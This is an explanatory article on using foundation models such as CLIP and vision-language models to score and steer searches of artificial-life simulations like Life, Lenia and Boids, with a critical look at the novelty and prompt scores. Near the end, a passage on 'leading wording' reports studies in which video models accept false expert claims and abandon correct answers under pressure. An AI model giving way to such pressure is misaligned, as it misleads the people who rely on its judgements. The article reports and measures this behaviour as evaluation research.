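# Foundation models as judges of artificial-life simulations

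## Artificial-life simulations and why models are asked to judge them

Artificial life is the study of life by building it, mostly in computer simulations. Its researchers want to understand life in general, beyond the one example biologists have, life on Earth. Christopher Langton, who organised an early conference in the field, called this "life as it could be". Researchers write simple rules for a small world, run it, and watch for anything lifelike, such as a pattern that holds together or copies itself, or a world that keeps changing in ways a person would want to keep watching.

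Watching the simulations is slow and hard to replace with a formula. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a large AI model that had learned to relate pictures to words for this task in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, and other groups have followed.

### Three simulated worlds

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A person sets up the first pattern, and these rules determine every later one. Some patterns stay the same, some cycle through a few shapes, and some move across the grid. The best-known moving pattern is the glider, five live cells that re-form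 one cell further along the diagonal every four steps.

Changing the numbers in the rule gives a different world. Each rule specifies, for every neighbour count from zero to eight, whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a live one survives. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules, including Conway's. Researchers use the word substrate for a family of rules that share a form but differ in their settings.

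Lenia is a relative of Life in which cells have continuous values instead of being live or dead, and space and time are continuous too (Chan, *Lenia*, 2018). Chan's follow-up paper, *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (2020), describes the update. The program takes a weighted sum over a circular neighbourhood, with most of the weight in a ring. A smooth function turns that sum into growth or decay, and the program adds a small fraction of the result to the old value. The resulting patterns look like pond water under a microscope. Chan catalogued more than 400 "species" in 18 families, many of them soft-edged blobs that swim.

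*Continuous Game of Life* (2026), which presents a newer substrate similar to Lenia, reports that Lenia's gliders tend to become unstable and vanish as the time step shrinks towards zero. So a creature's existence may depend partly on a numerical setting that a viewer never sees.

Craig Reynolds introduced Boids in 1987 to model flocks of birds and schools of fish. Bird-like objects move on a plane, with no grid, and each steers by what its neighbours are doing. In the version that Kumar and colleagues used, every boid carries a copy of the same small neural network, which turns it left or right according to the positions of the boids nearest to it. The substrate is the set of all possible weights for that network. Depending on the weights, the boids can form flocks, snaking lines or circles.

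A run is one execution of a simulation from a starting state. Kumar and colleagues describe it with three functions. One draws a starting state s₀, a second (Step) advances the world by one tick, and a third (Render) turns a state into a picture. The image of a run after T ticks is then

Render(Step(Step(… Step(s₀) …))), with Step applied T times.

Rendering hardly matters in Life, since live cells can be black and dead ones white. In Lenia, someone has to choose colours for the values. The choice is even freer in some substrates, such as neural cellular automata, which use a neural network as the update rule. Their states have no meaning to a human eye, so the designer has to invent a picture for them. The same run can also be presented as a video or a table of numbers. Each form leaves something out; for example, a single frame of a glider shows five live cells but not that the pattern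 moves.

### Why a run is hard to score

Researchers mostly can't tell from a world's rules how it will behave, so they can't pick out the good worlds by reading the rules. In Life, for example, a five-cell starting pattern called the R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle and has released six gliders by then, which would be hard to foresee from the five cells. Prediction is also limited in principle, because whether a given target pattern will ever appear from a given start is undecidable in Life, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. The general solution is to run the simulation and observe what happens.

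Settings close to a good one are not reliably good either. Kumar and colleagues took two Boids worlds with distinct behaviour and moved the parameters in a straight line from one to the other. The worlds in between behaved like neither and looked disordered. This is part of why design by hand takes so long. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose researchers co-wrote the paper, estimates that the most compelling simulations took months, if not years, of work. The estimate is plausible, though the company has an interest in promoting its automated method.

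After running a simulation and observing it, researchers still have to decide how to score the result. A simple metric is enough when the aim is narrow. For example, researchers have searched for Lenia creatures that move fast and for simulated plants that survive in large numbers. There is no such simple metric for "lifelike" or "interesting", and the formal measures proposed for these qualities perform poorly.

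The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, give the example of a 1,000-character string that repeats "01". A 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times produces the string, so its complexity is low. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers approximate it, typically by measuring how far a file compresses.

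A deeper problem with Kolmogorov complexity is that it doesn't measure how interesting a simulation is to watch. Random static scores near the top because it has no description shorter than itself, yet nobody wants to watch it. Any frame from a run of Life scores low because a short program can reproduce it from the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps. The R-pentomino, which changes chaotically for about a thousand steps, therefore scores almost as low as a square block that never moves. Among subtler measures, sophistication measures the complexity of the class an object is typical of, and assembly theory counts the fewest steps needed to build the object from basic parts. Kumar and colleagues judge that such measures are either hard to compute or miss what people mean by complexity.

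Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, provides some direct evidence for the second complaint. Small networks of mathematical functions generated the pictures, so the size of a network is a crude measure of its picture's complexity. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) compared network size with visitors' ratings and found correlations of 0.12 for the number of nodes and 0.11 for the number of connections, both close to zero. The average picture had only 1.37 ratings, and ratings this sparse are noisy, which lowers any correlation, but it would take a lot of noise to hide a strong link.

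### Selection by eye

The older approach was to let a person choose. The zoologist Richard Dawkins wrote the best-known early program of this kind, Biomorphs, for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. A biomorph is a branching line drawing that grows from nine numbers, its genes. Eight of them set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets how many times the figure branches. Dawkins recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* that the screen showed a parent surrounded by its offspring, each with one gene changed slightly up or down. The user clicked on one of the offspring, which became the next parent. After enough rounds, shapes like insects and flowers appeared.

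The user can choose biomorphs without a theory of what makes a good one. As Martin and colleagues point out, Dawkins selected figures by their overall look, not by any feature a program could have measured. Their analysis of some 46 million gene combinations suggests that random mutation produces simple shapes far more often than complicated ones, sometimes by many orders of magnitude, so a user who wants the rare shapes has to keep selecting them.

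Biomorphs started the field of interactive evolutionary computation. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a formula, and copies the best with small changes. In the interactive kind, a person replaces the formula. Artificial-life researchers have relied on this method heavily. Chan, for example, used it to find many of the Lenia species.

Rating candidates in interactive evolution tires people. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations. Inconsistency mattered less, since simulated searches coped well with ratings that changed over time. Takagi also noted that a person can compare a screenful of still pictures at a glance, but must take in sounds and movies one at a time and remember the earlier ones. This is a serious limit for artificial life, where most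 runs worth judging are movies.

Picbreeder, which opened in August 2007, was meant to reduce fatigue by spreading the work of selection across many people. A visitor saw 15 pictures, selected the appealing ones, and got 15 descendants. When satisfied, the visitor published a picture, and anybody else could then "branch" it, or continue breeding from it. Earlier group projects had pooled votes on a single population, which was very slow. The Living Image Project, for example, got through 25 generations in 14 months.

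Within three years the site held over 7,500 pictures, produced through more than 155,000 selections. The average published picture had taken about 20 generations in its final session, much as Takagi would have predicted, but branching brought the total to about 151 once its ancestors were included. Of the 763 top-rated pictures, only 1.97% had needed 20 generations or fewer. Secretan and colleagues infer that a lone user would probably not have reached the rest. That seems right, but more generations did not by themselves make a picture popular, since the correlation between total generations and ratings was just 0.088.

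Human attention was still scarce on Picbreeder. Most visitors only looked. Ten people, about 2% of the registered users, published over half of the top-rated pictures, and one enthusiast published more than 2,500 pictures. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site had almost 10,000 pictures and a little over 1,000 users. Artificial-life researchers want to search spaces too large for that level of participation. The version of Lenia that Kumar and colleagues used has 45 numbers for the rule and another 3,072 for the starting pattern, so no plausible crowd of volunteers would watch a fair sample of the possible simulations.

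### A model in the user's chair

This is why researchers are interested in foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, including ones their developers never had in mind. A foundation model represents an image or a piece of text as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. A vision-language model relates images to text. Some embed both in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the word "dog", and the closeness of two embeddings gives a similarity score without anyone asking the model a question. Others take an image and a question and reply in words. Such a reply, whether an answer, a rating or a choice, is a prompted verdict.

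The judge is the model whose output counts as the assessment. The term is common in testing AI systems. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026), for example, describes using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge of AI-generated images and videos of physical interactions. The model gets the same material as the human raters, including the scoring rubric, and fills in the scores.

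Foundation models are attractive judges for artificial life because they can assess many generations without the fatigue a person would feel. They have also been trained on a very large number of human pictures and captions, so their embeddings may reflect what looks similar or striking to people. How well they do this will depend on the model and the question.

A judge can do two different jobs. One is to measure runs that already exist. Kumar and colleagues tracked how fast the embedding of a Lenia run changed, and found that the change levelled off just when the run began to look static. This is a useful signal for when to stop a simulation, and measuring it does not change the run.

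The judge's other job is to steer a search. A program proposes settings, runs them, shows the results to the judge, keeps what the judge prefers, varies it and repeats. This is interactive evolution with a model in place of the person. In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) took a 1980s art program in which an artist bred three-dimensional forms by picking from 16 on a screen, a process they call tedious, and had Gemini pick winners from pairs instead. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) made the same substitution in Picbreeder. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) added a second model that proposes the next target based on what a simulation has produced so far, so the goal no longer comes from a person either.

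The difference matters because errors that are rare when a judge measures runs become much more common among the results when it steers a search. If a judge wrongly passes one dull run in a thousand, someone who uses it on a hundred dull runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. But if a search puts all 262,144 Life-like rules through the same judge, and only 50 deserve to pass, it returns at best those 50 along with about 260 dull ones, so more than four in five of its discoveries are mistakes. A search that breeds from its high scorers, instead of checking every rule in turn, will also move towards whatever settings trigger the error.

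Any such judge raises three questions. The first is what it responds to. Two runs with identical behaviour can look very different in different colours, and a score based on one late frame can't measure movement. The second is how it goes wrong, both on an ordinary run and under a search that keeps whatever scores high. The third is how anyone would detect these problems. The standard for "worth watching" ultimately has to be human judgment, but models were brought in because human judgments are scarce. On Picbreeder, at least half of the published pictures had one rating or none.

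## Scoring a run by comparing images and text

Kumar and colleagues did most of their judging with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP produces embeddings rather than text, so its judgement of a run is always a similarity score. These scores take little compute and are repeatable. Before starting a search, researchers can also work out on paper how certain kinds of run will score.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

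In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. Each round of training uses a batch of N pictures and their N texts, where N was 32,768. Of the N² possible picture-text pairs, only N are correct, and training adjusts both networks to make the embeddings in those pairs more similar and the embeddings in the other N² − N pairs less similar. The embedding of a dog photograph ends up near that of the word "dog" because training pushes the photograph to match its own caption better than the other 32,767 in the batch.

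The similarity here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The denominator divides out their lengths as vectors, so only direction matters. The similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles, and −1 for those that point in opposite directions.

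CLIP was trained on captioned images, so it is good at separating pictures that people would describe differently. Radford and colleagues found that it is much worse at some other tasks. It counts objects poorly, and it performed near chance at detecting small features in surveillance footage, such as a person standing in a corner. It read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a simple classifier on raw pixels, and its training data contained almost no similar images. Frames from artificial life are also unusual pictures, and the part that matters may be tiny. For example, a glider fills five of the 4,096 cells in a 64 × 64 world.

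Similarity scores also need careful interpretation. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found that CLIP's embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated items have an average similarity well above 0. It also found that pictures and texts occupy separate regions, with a gap between them. Researchers still disagree about the cause of this gap, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews several competing explanations. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) plots embeddings from two versions of CLIP and a related model, and in all three a picture is far from its matching text.

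CLIP can rate a picture as more similar to an unrelated picture than to a perfect description of its own content. Researchers can still use CLIP to rank many runs against one prompt, but a similarity of 0.3 to "a caterpillar" doesn't mean a 30% match, and they can't compare that score with the similarity between two frames.

### Three scores from one measurement

Kumar and colleagues call their method Automated Search for Artificial Life, or ASAL. They posted the paper as a preprint in December 2024, and the journal *Artificial Life* published it in 2025. ASAL has three scores, all using cosine similarity. In the formulas below, θ stands for the settings of a run and I(θ, T) for the embedding of its picture after T ticks.

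When the researcher has a target in mind, they write a prompt, and ASAL searches for the settings with the highest

prompt score(θ) = average over T of sim( I(θ, T), embedding of the prompt for time T ).

The average covers only the times for which there is a prompt. In the simplest searches, that is the last frame alone.

The novelty score needs no prompt. ASAL takes each frame, finds the most similar earlier frame in the same run, and records how similar the two are:

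novelty score(θ) = average over T of [ the largest sim( I(θ, T), I(θ, T′) ) among all earlier times T′ ].

A low value means more novelty, because each frame is unlike everything before it. ASAL treats the settings with the lowest value as the most open-ended, meaning that the system keeps producing new and interesting things.

As an example, suppose a run has three frames whose embeddings lie in a plane, so that a single angle describes each one. The first frame has no earlier frame to compare it with, which leaves two comparisons to average.

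| Run | Angles of the frames | Frame 2 and its nearest past | Frame 3 and its nearest past | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps changing | 0°, 60°, 120° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Oscillates | 0°, 60°, 0° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Frozen | 0°, 0°, 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the run that keeps changing, frame 3 has a similarity of −0.5 to frame 1 and 0.5 to frame 2, and the score uses the larger value, 0.5. The oscillator's third frame exactly repeats its first, so their similarity is 1, which raises the average. Kumar and colleagues also tried a score based on the variance of the embeddings, but it gave worse results in preliminary experiments. That is unsurprising, since the variance stays high for as long as a run flips between two very different pictures.

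Real frames are much closer together than the frames in this example. In the Lenia runs that Baid and colleagues scored, a typical frame had a similarity of about 0.95 to its nearest predecessor, an angle of about 18°. A dull run and a lively one may therefore differ by only a few hundredths.

The third score is for surveying a substrate. It compares runs with one another instead of comparing a run with its own past:

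diversity score = average over runs θ and times T of [ the largest sim( I(θ, T), I(θ′, T) ) among all other runs θ′ ].

Again, lower is better. A set of runs scores well if even the two most similar runs in it look different.

### What the searches found

For single prompts, Kumar and colleagues searched Lenia, Boids and Particle Life. In Particle Life, thousands of coloured particles attract or repel one another, and a table specifies how strongly each colour responds to each other colour. In each of 10,000 rounds, the search algorithm tried 16 candidate settings and moved towards those that scored well, for a total of 160,000 runs per prompt. The researchers judged by eye that many results fitted their prompts, and they attributed most failures to substrates that couldn't form the target shape.

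The search also used prompts in sequence. With "one cell" for an early frame and "two cells" for a later one, it found a neural cellular automaton whose rule makes a cell divide. One of the rules found with prompt sequences also worked from a starting state that wasn't used in the search, which is some evidence that the search had found a process and not just a way to produce two particular images.

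The prompt score can also be used as a measurement. Kumar and colleagues searched for "a caterpillar" in Particle Life with different numbers of particles, and found one only when there were at least 1,000. They connect this to the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different", the idea that large collections can behave in ways that small ones can't. A simpler explanation may be that a few hundred dots are too few to draw a caterpillar that CLIP would recognise. Telling these explanations apart would require a score that doesn't depend on the picture, such as a measure of whether the particles move together as one body.

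In another test, they varied the settings of the caterpillar world one at a time and recorded how much the prompt score changed. The most important setting was the interaction between green and yellow particles, which the caterpillar needs to form. They also measured the speed of a Lenia run's embedding, meaning how far it moves per tick. This speed levels off when the run starts to look static. Measuring it is probably the safest use of CLIP here, because it only requires that similar pictures get similar embeddings.

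The largest experiment applied the novelty score to all 262,144 Life-like rules. Each rule ran for 2,048 steps from 256 random starting grids, and CLIP embedded 32 frames per run, for a total of about 67 million runs and two billion images. The rules with the best scores produced structured patterns that neither died down nor became chaotic. Conway's Life ranked in the top 5%.

Life's rank in the top five per cent is a reasonable but loose sanity check. Five per cent of the rules is about 13,000, so thousands of them may rank above Life. Sakana AI describes several of the discovered rules as more open-ended than Life, and invites readers to imagine what they might contain, given that people have found spaceships and computers in Life. The score measures how much the picture changes when the world starts from random cells, so it is not evidence that the discovered rules contain anything similar.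 People built Life's computers deliberately, by placing cells in exact positions.

*The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (Yin, 2026) provides an outside check by testing the same 262,144 rules for patterns that multiply. A rule counted as positive if some pattern appeared in more and more copies as the run went on, and 20,152 rules (7.69%) did. A positive result had almost no correlation with ASAL's novelty score (−0.002). Yin concludes that self-replication is independent of the kind of visual novelty that CLIP measures.

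The result probably overstates how separate the novelty score is from self-replication. When Yin reran a sample of the rules for twice as long with the same criterion, 66% of those that had originally tested negative tested positive. Labels this unstable would hide a weak relationship, and the correlation can also be near zero when a relationship rises and then falls. Even so, the novelty score is probably little help in finding self-replicating worlds, although self-replication is one of the first things people look for in artificial life.

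The novelty search covered only this one substrate. Kumar and colleagues left out Lenia and Boids because novelty seemed hard to sustain there in early experiments. They left out neural cellular automata because they suspected that a substrate so flexible would produce novelty without meaningful structure. This second reason is a significant concession because it implies that a good novelty score is useful only if the substrate already rules out most ways of getting one without meaningful structure.

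### Whether "human-aligned" has been tested

To survey Lenia and Boids, Kumar and colleagues kept a population of 8,192 runs. In each of 100,000 rounds, they added 32 altered copies and removed the 32 runs closest to their neighbours. The Lenia set came to include many forms that look like cells and bacteria under a microscope. The Boids set included ordinary flocks as well as boids that snake or circle.

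They then repeated the surveys with CLIP replaced by either DINOv2 or a direct comparison of pixels. DINOv2 is a vision model that learned from pictures without captions, so it can't match prompts. They report that CLIP "seems slightly better" than DINOv2 at producing diversity as people understand it, and that both are better than comparing pixels.

This comparison is the paper's main evidence for calling the measurements "human-aligned". Kumar and colleagues compared the resulting sets of pictures by eye, and neither the paper nor its appendices report any human raters. They also cite earlier research which found that the representations in large vision models often resemble human ones. That is a good reason to try CLIP, but the earlier research did not use frames from cellular automata.

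The advantage over pixels is easy to believe, because a small creature that moves a few cells may share no pixels with its earlier position, and a pixel comparison then treats it as something new. The evidence for ranking CLIP above DINOv2 is much weaker, because the researchers saw only a slight difference in their own results. If the two are almost equal, training on captions may add little when a score only compares images with each other.

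### A second model that sets the targets

In ASAL++, the extension by Baid and colleagues, a small version of Google's Gemma 3 receives a video of the current Lenia run and writes the next target prompt. ASAL then adjusts the settings to match that prompt. One version of the method matches only the newest prompt, while the other tries to match all the prompts in order, so that earlier stages remain part of the run.

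The researchers started from nine prompts, including "a microbe", "a flower" and "a pepperoni pizza", and ran eight rounds from each, with 2,000 search steps per round. They measured novelty as one minus ASAL's similarity score, so higher is better. From the first round to the last, novelty rose by an average of 0.009 ± 0.004 in the version that matches only the newest prompt. In the version that matches the whole list of prompts, it rose by 0.002 ± 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

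Baid and colleagues present the 0.009 as an increase in diversity over ASAL. Seven of the nine starting prompts showed a gain, but a t-test on the nine differences gives a borderline p-value of about 0.054. The effect is also small. At similarities of around 0.95, it puts a typical frame between one and two degrees further from its nearest predecessor, and it is unclear whether a viewer would notice. The final run also had eight times as much search as the first, which may account for some of the gain. A fairer baseline would be plain ASAL with a single prompt and 16,000 steps.

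Another problem is that CLIP both guided the search and scored the results. The search kept the Lenia settings whose frames had CLIP embeddings closest to the prompt's, and the researchers then measured novelty with CLIP embeddings of the same frames. The search did not optimize novelty directly, which makes this less circular. But if some texture changes CLIP's embeddings a lot while a person would barely notice it, the search can select that texture and the novelty score will rise. Scoring the finished runs with DINOv2 as well would have been an easy check.

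The averages don't show that in some runs the patterns vanish and never come back. This happened more often in the version that matches the whole list. An empty screen counts as a new picture the first time it appears and as a perfect repeat after that. The novelty score therefore penalises a world that dies early, but it can reward one that dies just before the last frame, so the survival of patterns needs to be measured separately.

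Gemma's prompts also became less varied. It responded to the pizza with "pulsating bioluminescence", and when it started from the flower and could see the whole list, it proposed "fragment" four times in a row. Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data links pictures like Lenia's with biology. They still found the list-matching version's runs more coherent and easier to interpret, so that version may be better for some purposes despite its lower novelty score.

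### Four hard cases

**Flickering noise** is a grid on which every cell becomes live or dead at random on each tick. About half the cells in each frame are live, and any two frames have live cells in common on about a quarter of the grid. On raw pixels, with live cells as 1 and dead cells as 0, the cosine similarity of the two frames is about 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The noise therefore gets about the same score as the run in the worked example that kept changing, and it would keep that score for thousands of frames.

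CLIP should do better because every frame of static would get the same caption, so the frames' embeddings should be nearly identical. The top-ranked rules look structured, which fits this, but Kumar and colleagues do not report a score for pure noise. Since lively Lenia runs score about 0.95, static has to score clearly above the runs that people would prefer, not just "close to 1".

Suppose a run drifts slowly, with its embedding turning by 5° between each sampled frame and the next. Over 32 frames it turns by 155°, so the last embedding points almost opposite to the first. But each frame's nearest predecessor is always the frame just before it, so the score is cos 5°, or 0.996, close to the 1 that a frozen run gets. An oscillator that flips between two pictures whose embeddings are 60° apart gets 0.5 for its first flip and 1 for the other 30 comparisons, an average of 0.984. Its lower score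 ranks it as more open-ended than the drifting run.

Sampling only eight evenly spaced frames from the same drifting run makes the steps about 22° and improves the score to 0.93. Kumar's published example code takes eight frames from a Lenia run, while the survey of Life-like rules used 32. So a score means little without the number of frames, and gradual change, which is how most evolution looks, scores badly whenever the frames are close together.

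ASAL's scores depend on the rendered picture, so cycling the colours of a static world would count as novelty if CLIP's embeddings respond to colour. They appear to, since the map of Lenia forms that Kumar and colleagues made from CLIP embeddings groups them by colour as well as shape. This does not affect the Life-like rules as long as live cells keep one colour and dead cells another. The risk is greater in Particle Life++, where particles change colour as part of the rules and where Sakana AI reports that ASAL found open-ended simulations. A new colour there is a real change in how a particle behaves, but the score would improve just as much if colour had no effect on behaviour. Scoring the same runs again in grey would show how much of the novelty came from colour.

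**A still image that resembles the prompt.** In a single-prompt search, CLIP compares only the last frame with the text. Sakana AI lists "a self-replicating pattern" among the Lenia prompts and "cell division" among those for Particle Life. Both describe processes, but any run that ends with the right picture will match them, including one in which two blobs were there from the start and never moved. A sequence of prompts makes a false match harder, but a second cell that appears from nowhere would match "two cells" just as well as one that split off from the first. CLIP's weakness at counting adds to the problem.

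Kumar and colleagues note that the most expressive substrate possible would let the search set every pixel of a video directly. Such a substrate could satisfy any prompt but would be useless for studying how complex behaviour arises from simple rules. A matching picture is impressive to the extent that the substrate made it hard to produce, and the prompt score doesn't measure that difficulty.

### Whether open-endedness can be quantified at all

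All of this assumes that a number can capture open-endedness. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) notes that the definition is still debated, and Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham have argued that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point. Any measure relies on a model of what the system does, but an open-ended system will eventually do something the model doesn't cover. The measure will then miss the kind of novelty it was supposed to detect.

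Stepney and Hickinbotham still see a use for measurement. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recommend starting with measures that work on any system, then devising new ones for the particular innovations that appear. They did this for a simulated chemistry in which parasites and hosts kept evolving to counter each other.

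An older way of measuring open-endedness, by counting, can mislead unless the effect of luck is removed. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, simulated a world of small creatures that eat one another and reproduce. They counted how long each gene lasted, defining a gene as a particular value of an inherited trait, such as a speed of 3. To correct for luck, they ran a "shadow" copy of the world with the same births and deaths but with genes chosen at random. Before this correction, the total activity calculated from the counts seemed to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs. After it, none did.

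The creatures may simply not be open-ended. But de Pinho and Sinapayen acknowledge that their test can't detect new kinds of component, because they had to decide in advance what to count. If the creatures had started to form cooperating groups, for example, a count of speeds and lifespans might not have shown it.

Kumar and colleagues accept that open-endedness is subjective, but argue that the subjectivity can go into the representation, which "embodies the observer". On this view, the novelty score measures how much a run keeps changing for an observer who groups pictures as CLIP does, and a different observer would need a different model. The approach also avoids de Pinho and Sinapayen's difficulty, because nobody has to list the components beforehand. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) uses the same argument and a similar nearest-past comparison for a program that makes art, although there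 the score helps regulate the program and is not its main objective.

I think this reply supports the modest claim that a run keeps looking different to something like a human viewer, if CLIP is close enough to one. It doesn't show that the changes have any value. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026), which also measures novelty with CLIP embeddings, states explicitly that a high score on its measure means a picture is statistically unusual, not necessarily that it has aesthetic or semantic value.

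The reply also does not fully answer Stepney and Hickinbotham, because CLIP is a fixed model of what pictures contain. People who watch Life long enough learn to recognise gliders and then notice what happens when gliders collide, whereas CLIP embeds a given image the same way however many runs it has processed.

Also, the novelty score can only rank runs over a limited period, while the definition of open-endedness requires novelty that doesn't stop. In the example code, each embedding is a direction in a space of 512 dimensions. Only a finite number of directions can all be at least 5° apart, just as only so many pins fit on a globe if no two may be within a mile of each other. Once a run has no room left for another, every later frame is within 5° of an earlier one. The same is true of any smaller angle, so the score of a run that never ends must approach 1, the score of a frozen screen,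 whatever happens in it. With 512 dimensions the number of such directions is enormous, so this has no effect on a comparison of 32 frames.

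## Asking a model for a verdict in words

Unlike CLIP, a vision-language model that writes text can answer questions about a run. Its answer can be "yes", "4 out of 5" or "the second one", or a description of whether a pattern split in two or just faded. But the researcher has more to decide, including what to ask, which pictures to send and in what order, and each choice can change the verdict.

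The model cuts each picture into small squares, turns every square into a list of numbers, and places these lists in one sequence with the words of the question. It then calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Both the picture and the wording of the question affect this calculation, and nothing guarantees that the picture will have more influence. A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable word.

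### Forms of question

Yes-or-no answers are easy to count, but a guess is right about half the time. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all 522 tasks with the pictures and videos removed. The model scored 6.6%, compared with 53.6% with them, and most of its correct answers without them were on questions with two possible answers. In one task, it correctly answered that a musician could not touch the director without standing up, and explained that the director was too far away, though it had no picture. A sensible explanation is therefore not evidence that the judge used the simulation run.

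Ratings let a researcher rank many runs, but the numbers have no fixed meaning. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (Pham, 2026), models rated the motion of simulated laptops, drawers and similar objects from 0 to 5, while people rated motion from 0 to 10. A 4 from one judge can't be compared directly with a 4 from another, but the two judges' rankings can be compared.

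Asking a judge to choose between two runs avoids the problem of scale, but it produces a winner even when both runs are dull. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) showed judges the outputs of competing computer-vision methods and asked which was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The judges had to choose one, so their guesses looked the same as their real choices. Two human raters could also answer "cannot tell", and one of them did so on 30% of the questions.

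Labels from a list, such as "frozen", "repeating" or "chaotic", are easy to compare with a program's own classification, but the list also gives hints. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) cut a segment out of each video and tested whether models would fill the gap with what usually happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, picked the correct sequence from four options 70% of the time, but succeeded only 38% of the time when it had to write its own summary. People scored 82% when choosing from the options and 78% when writing a summary.

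A checklist replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark of physical interactions mentioned earlier, used a judge to check whether the right tool was present and whether the object ended in the right state. The score was the percentage of items passed. A Lenia checklist could include whether a bright region keeps its outline and whether it moves, but someone would still have to decide which items a pattern must pass to count as "alive".

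### Forms of evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | Shape, texture, number of objects | All change over time |
| Strip of frames in one picture | Differences between moments | Events between the frames, and fine detail if each frame is small |
| Video | Motion and the order of events | Events in any frames that the model's software skips |
| Numbers | Exact cell values, positions and counts | The overall form, unless the judge can work it out |
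| Logs | Births, deaths, messages and other recorded events | Anything the program doesn't record |

A strip of frames may show a judge changes that it would miss in a video. Sethuraman and colleagues blacked out most of each frame, so that a viewer had to combine several frames to see the whole scene. People could still answer questions about almost all the videos they had understood before, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%. When the researchers put the same blacked-out frames in a two-by-two grid, every model regained most of its lost accuracy. They found a likely cause in one open model, whose vision component compares squares within short groups of frames but not across groups.

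Numbers are the better choice when the question has an exact answer. *VDAWorld* (2025) tested whether models could produce the next nine steps of the Game of Life from a picture of the starting position. Gemini 3.0 scored 0.83 out of 1 on the first step and about 0.74 on the ninth, and had particular trouble identifying complicated starting positions. A method that turned the picture into a program and ran it got every step right. An artificial-life researcher already has the program, so it makes little sense to have a model count cells from a picture. Logs suit worlds whose events are hard to see, such as TerraLingua, where a model reads the records of a society of language-model agents.

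### One run and two questions

Suppose a Lenia run produces a soft-edged ring that drifts right, slows and stops, and a judge receives eight frames from the run. The replies below are invented to illustrate the effect of wording.

A judge asked "Is anything alive here?" might reply, "Yes, a cell-like organism is swimming to the right." The question introduced the idea of life, and the word "anything" made one blob enough for a yes. The reply's description also assumes the conclusion, because "organism" and "swimming" already imply life.

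The same judge might respond to the prompt "Describe what changes between the frames" by saying that a bright ring with a dark centre moves right in frames 1 to 4 and stays in place from frame 5. The researcher can check each part of this reply against the saved cell values. The first reply left out that the ring stops, which matters for any judgement about life.

Even the second question isn't fully neutral, because "what changes" implies that something does. A judge shown a frozen run may therefore invent a difference. A safer version would be "Compare the frames, and if nothing changes, say so." A second call can then judge whether the description meets a stated definition of "alive".

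### Leading wording

Sethuraman and colleagues measured how much a confident claim can sway a judge. They showed models a video with a false statement about it, attributed to a video expert, and asked whether the statement was true. People rejected 89.6% of the false statements and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. The other ten models rejected between 25.5% and 48.1%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

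The kind of question also affects how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. *Flattery in Motion* (Zhou, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) pressed older video models to change answers that they had first got right. The models abandoned about 10% of these answers on questions about where a scene took place, and about 23% on questions about what would happen next. "Is it alive?" is probably closer to the second kind, because a viewer has to interpret the picture to answer it.

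Artificial-life prompts can be leading without containing any false claim. In their instructions to Gemma, Baid and colleagues described the run as an "artificial life simulation", called earlier prompts "ecological niches" and asked for "interesting lifelike behaviour". They suspected that Gemma kept proposing biological targets because of its training data, but the instructions are a simpler explanation. Repeating the experiment without the biological words would help to separate the two explanations.

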